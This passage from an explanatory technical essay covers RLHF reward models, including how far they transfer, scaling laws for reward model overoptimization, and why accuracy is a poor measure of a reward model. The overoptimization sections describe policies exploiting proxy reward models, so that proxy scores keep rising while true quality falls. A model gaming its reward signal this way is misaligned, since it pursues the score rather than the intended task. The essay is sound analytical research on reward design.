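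The trial runs had worse side effects. When the team trained on HH-RLHF prompts without first removing examples with missing or degenerate answers, coding and instruction-following got noticeably worse. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were hard for the reward model to score consistently, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. The team also excluded prompts with complex constraints and tasks requiring tools, because the reward model couldn't reliably determine whether an answer met the requirements. The reward model could therefore train an unfamiliar policy, but only on prompts whose answers it could score reliably.

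In the tests reported in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), reward models likewise had more trouble with a change of subject than with a change in the model writing the answers. The researchers trained the reward models on answers from GLM models, then used them to choose the best of several answers from either a GLM model or Llama 3 8B Instruct. Choosing from more answers usually improved the results for both models, with exceptions only in graduate-level science questions and coding. One reward model, which had learned to check individual steps of mathematical solutions, did badly on the science questions whichever model had answered them.

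### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reinforcement learning also creates a problem that a fixed test set can miss, because it searches for whatever the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this search can go before answers get worse.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to judge answers, because having people do so throughout training would have been expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and treated the gold model's score as the true score. The true score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy's score kept rising.

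Two formulas fit the true score *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. *R* starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β is already the weight of the KL penalty here.) The true score rises early on, when the *a* term dominates, and eventually falls because the *b* term grows faster. This happens more gradually in the formula for reinforcement learning, because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*.

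Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-n, numbers chosen only for illustration. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives these true scores:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | 4 | 16 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.64 | 1.84 | 4.00 | 5.91 | 10.00 |
| True score | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), here at about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the score would reach 1.36 at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and return to zero at about 55. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

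Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, the true score would rise on average half as much as the proxy and would never decline. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where a rule the reward model has learned, such as preferring longer answers, becomes unreliable.

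Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with the reward model's size, but the smaller *b* can have a large effect. In the example, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and move it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More comparisons also raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation, although the constants didn't follow a simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help.

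The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. This suggests that how far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends more on the reward model than on the policy, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes from one family. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping training earlier and did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

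The formula also suggests why new comparisons help. If developers divide the same distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the predicted true score rises by *b d* log *k*. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds of half the distance would raise the predicted score from 1.36 to 2.3. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The prediction is at least consistent with Ziegler and colleagues' finding that fresh comparisons improved summaries.

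Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for the true score.

Gao's curves don't account for labellers' mistakes, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. The curve for what people want could therefore start to fall earlier than the curve for what labellers approve of.

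### Returns to more data and larger models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer the rule for data that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in true score Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in braces sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks making answers worse.

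The logarithm appears because the problem resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only about 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n on 128 prompts that the proxies had not seen. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true score and one based on log *M* explained 99.0%, which barely distinguishes the two. The square-root curve fit better for the larger proxies. Under either rule, developers need about ten times as many comparisons for each further gain in peak true score of roughly the same size. The pattern also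 held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

The theory poorly describes how a reward model handles new prompts. It treats every answer's true score as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others, whereas a neural network can apply what it has learned to similar answers. The fit is therefore better evidence than the proof. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the amount of data. Hou and colleagues separated these effects on mathematics problems and found that, for the same amount of data, more questions helped a reward model more than more solutions to each question.

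Hou and colleagues trained policies with up to 200 billion parameters, whereas Aouad and colleagues trained none. Their reward models learned from correctness labels in mathematics and coding as well as from preferences, and most of their tests used questions with right answers. A 9-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 50.7% on five tests. PPO raised that to 52.3% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. On AlignBench, which measures chat quality, PPO did better with the smaller reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted noise in the human preferences.

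Other ways of scaling up also brought limited gains. As the policy trained on a pool of more than 200,000 prompts, its reward kept rising, but its scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may have less to gain on the same tests, as in Gao's experiments.

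Policy training is another limit, besides the reward model. Using the reward model to choose the best of several answers improved scores much more than training the policy on the same number of answers per prompt. The reward model could evidently pick out good answers that the policy didn't learn to give reliably.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the preferred answer in held-out pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak support for a related measure, held-out loss, since reward models with the same loss seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well. But accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher.

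Razin and colleagues analyse how a policy learns from these scores in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). One step of a proof there puts a lower limit on how fast training raises the probability of an answer *y*. The limit includes a term proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)^2\,\big[r(x,y) - V(x)\big]$$

where *V* is the policy's average score on the prompt. The term is small if the answer scores only slightly above average, or if the policy rarely gives it. Accuracy measures neither.

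Suppose a policy gives two answers to each prompt equally often. One reward model always ranks them correctly but scores them 1.00 and 1.01. Another scores them 0 and 1 but reverses the order on a fifth of prompts. On average, the less accurate model initially pushes the policy towards the better answers about 60 times as hard, so it could produce the better policy if training is limited. The spread of scores also depends on what the policy writes, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may give another policy's answers nearly equal scores.

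Developers could multiply the scores to widen the gaps, but that would also magnify any noise. Chang and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Rufus-Air to search the web. Dividing rewards by their spread within each group of 16 answers gave a lone success the same weight whether it beat the others by 1.0 or 0.1. Without this rescaling, the model did better in every matched comparison on a held-out set.

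A policy's own accuracy at ranking answers can be an even more misleading measure. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) compared 17 versions of Llama 2 trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They measured how often each policy gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They then used Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, to compare each policy's own answers to 300 prompts with the base model's. Policies that ranked answers more accurately tended to have their own answers rated above the base model's less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78. With a second public reward model, the correlation was −0.79.

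The training rewards only the difference in likelihood between two answers, so both can become less likely while the gap between them widens. This happened with Pythia in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments. In a related experiment on driving decisions, one Llama 2 policy ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of its own samples degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the fragment "textt".

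The negative correlation holds under fairly narrow conditions. All 17 runs started from base models without SFT, and some used methods that trained the model much more aggressively than ordinary DPO. Standard DPO did not collapse, and its answers had a 66% to 68% win rate against the base model's when scored by the Skywork judge. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, SimPO first improved the answers and then made them worse. Its win rate with the two judges was 63% to 65% after the usual amount of training, but only 33% to 34% after three times as much. These results are a reason not to choose an offline policy by its ranking accuracy. They don't show that training with a more accurate separate reward model produces a worse chatbot. The outside judges were also reward models rather than people.

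### Where reuse is justified

A reward model can reasonably be called reusable on new subjects within a task it has learned to judge, and on other models' answers to the same kind of prompt. Examples include summaries of news as well as Reddit posts, and ordinary chat written by a much larger model from another family. The reward model isn't reusable for every chatbot request, as the Rufus-Air team found with complex instructions and tool use.

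Even on suitable prompts, the signal is reliable only for a limited amount of optimisation. Larger reward models and more varied comparisons extend that range, but with diminishing returns. Developers can't tell from a rising reward where the range ends, and the reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is at best a rough guide, so they need fresh judgements of the policy's current answers. Within that range, a fixed set of comparisons can still improve answers that nobody has labelled.
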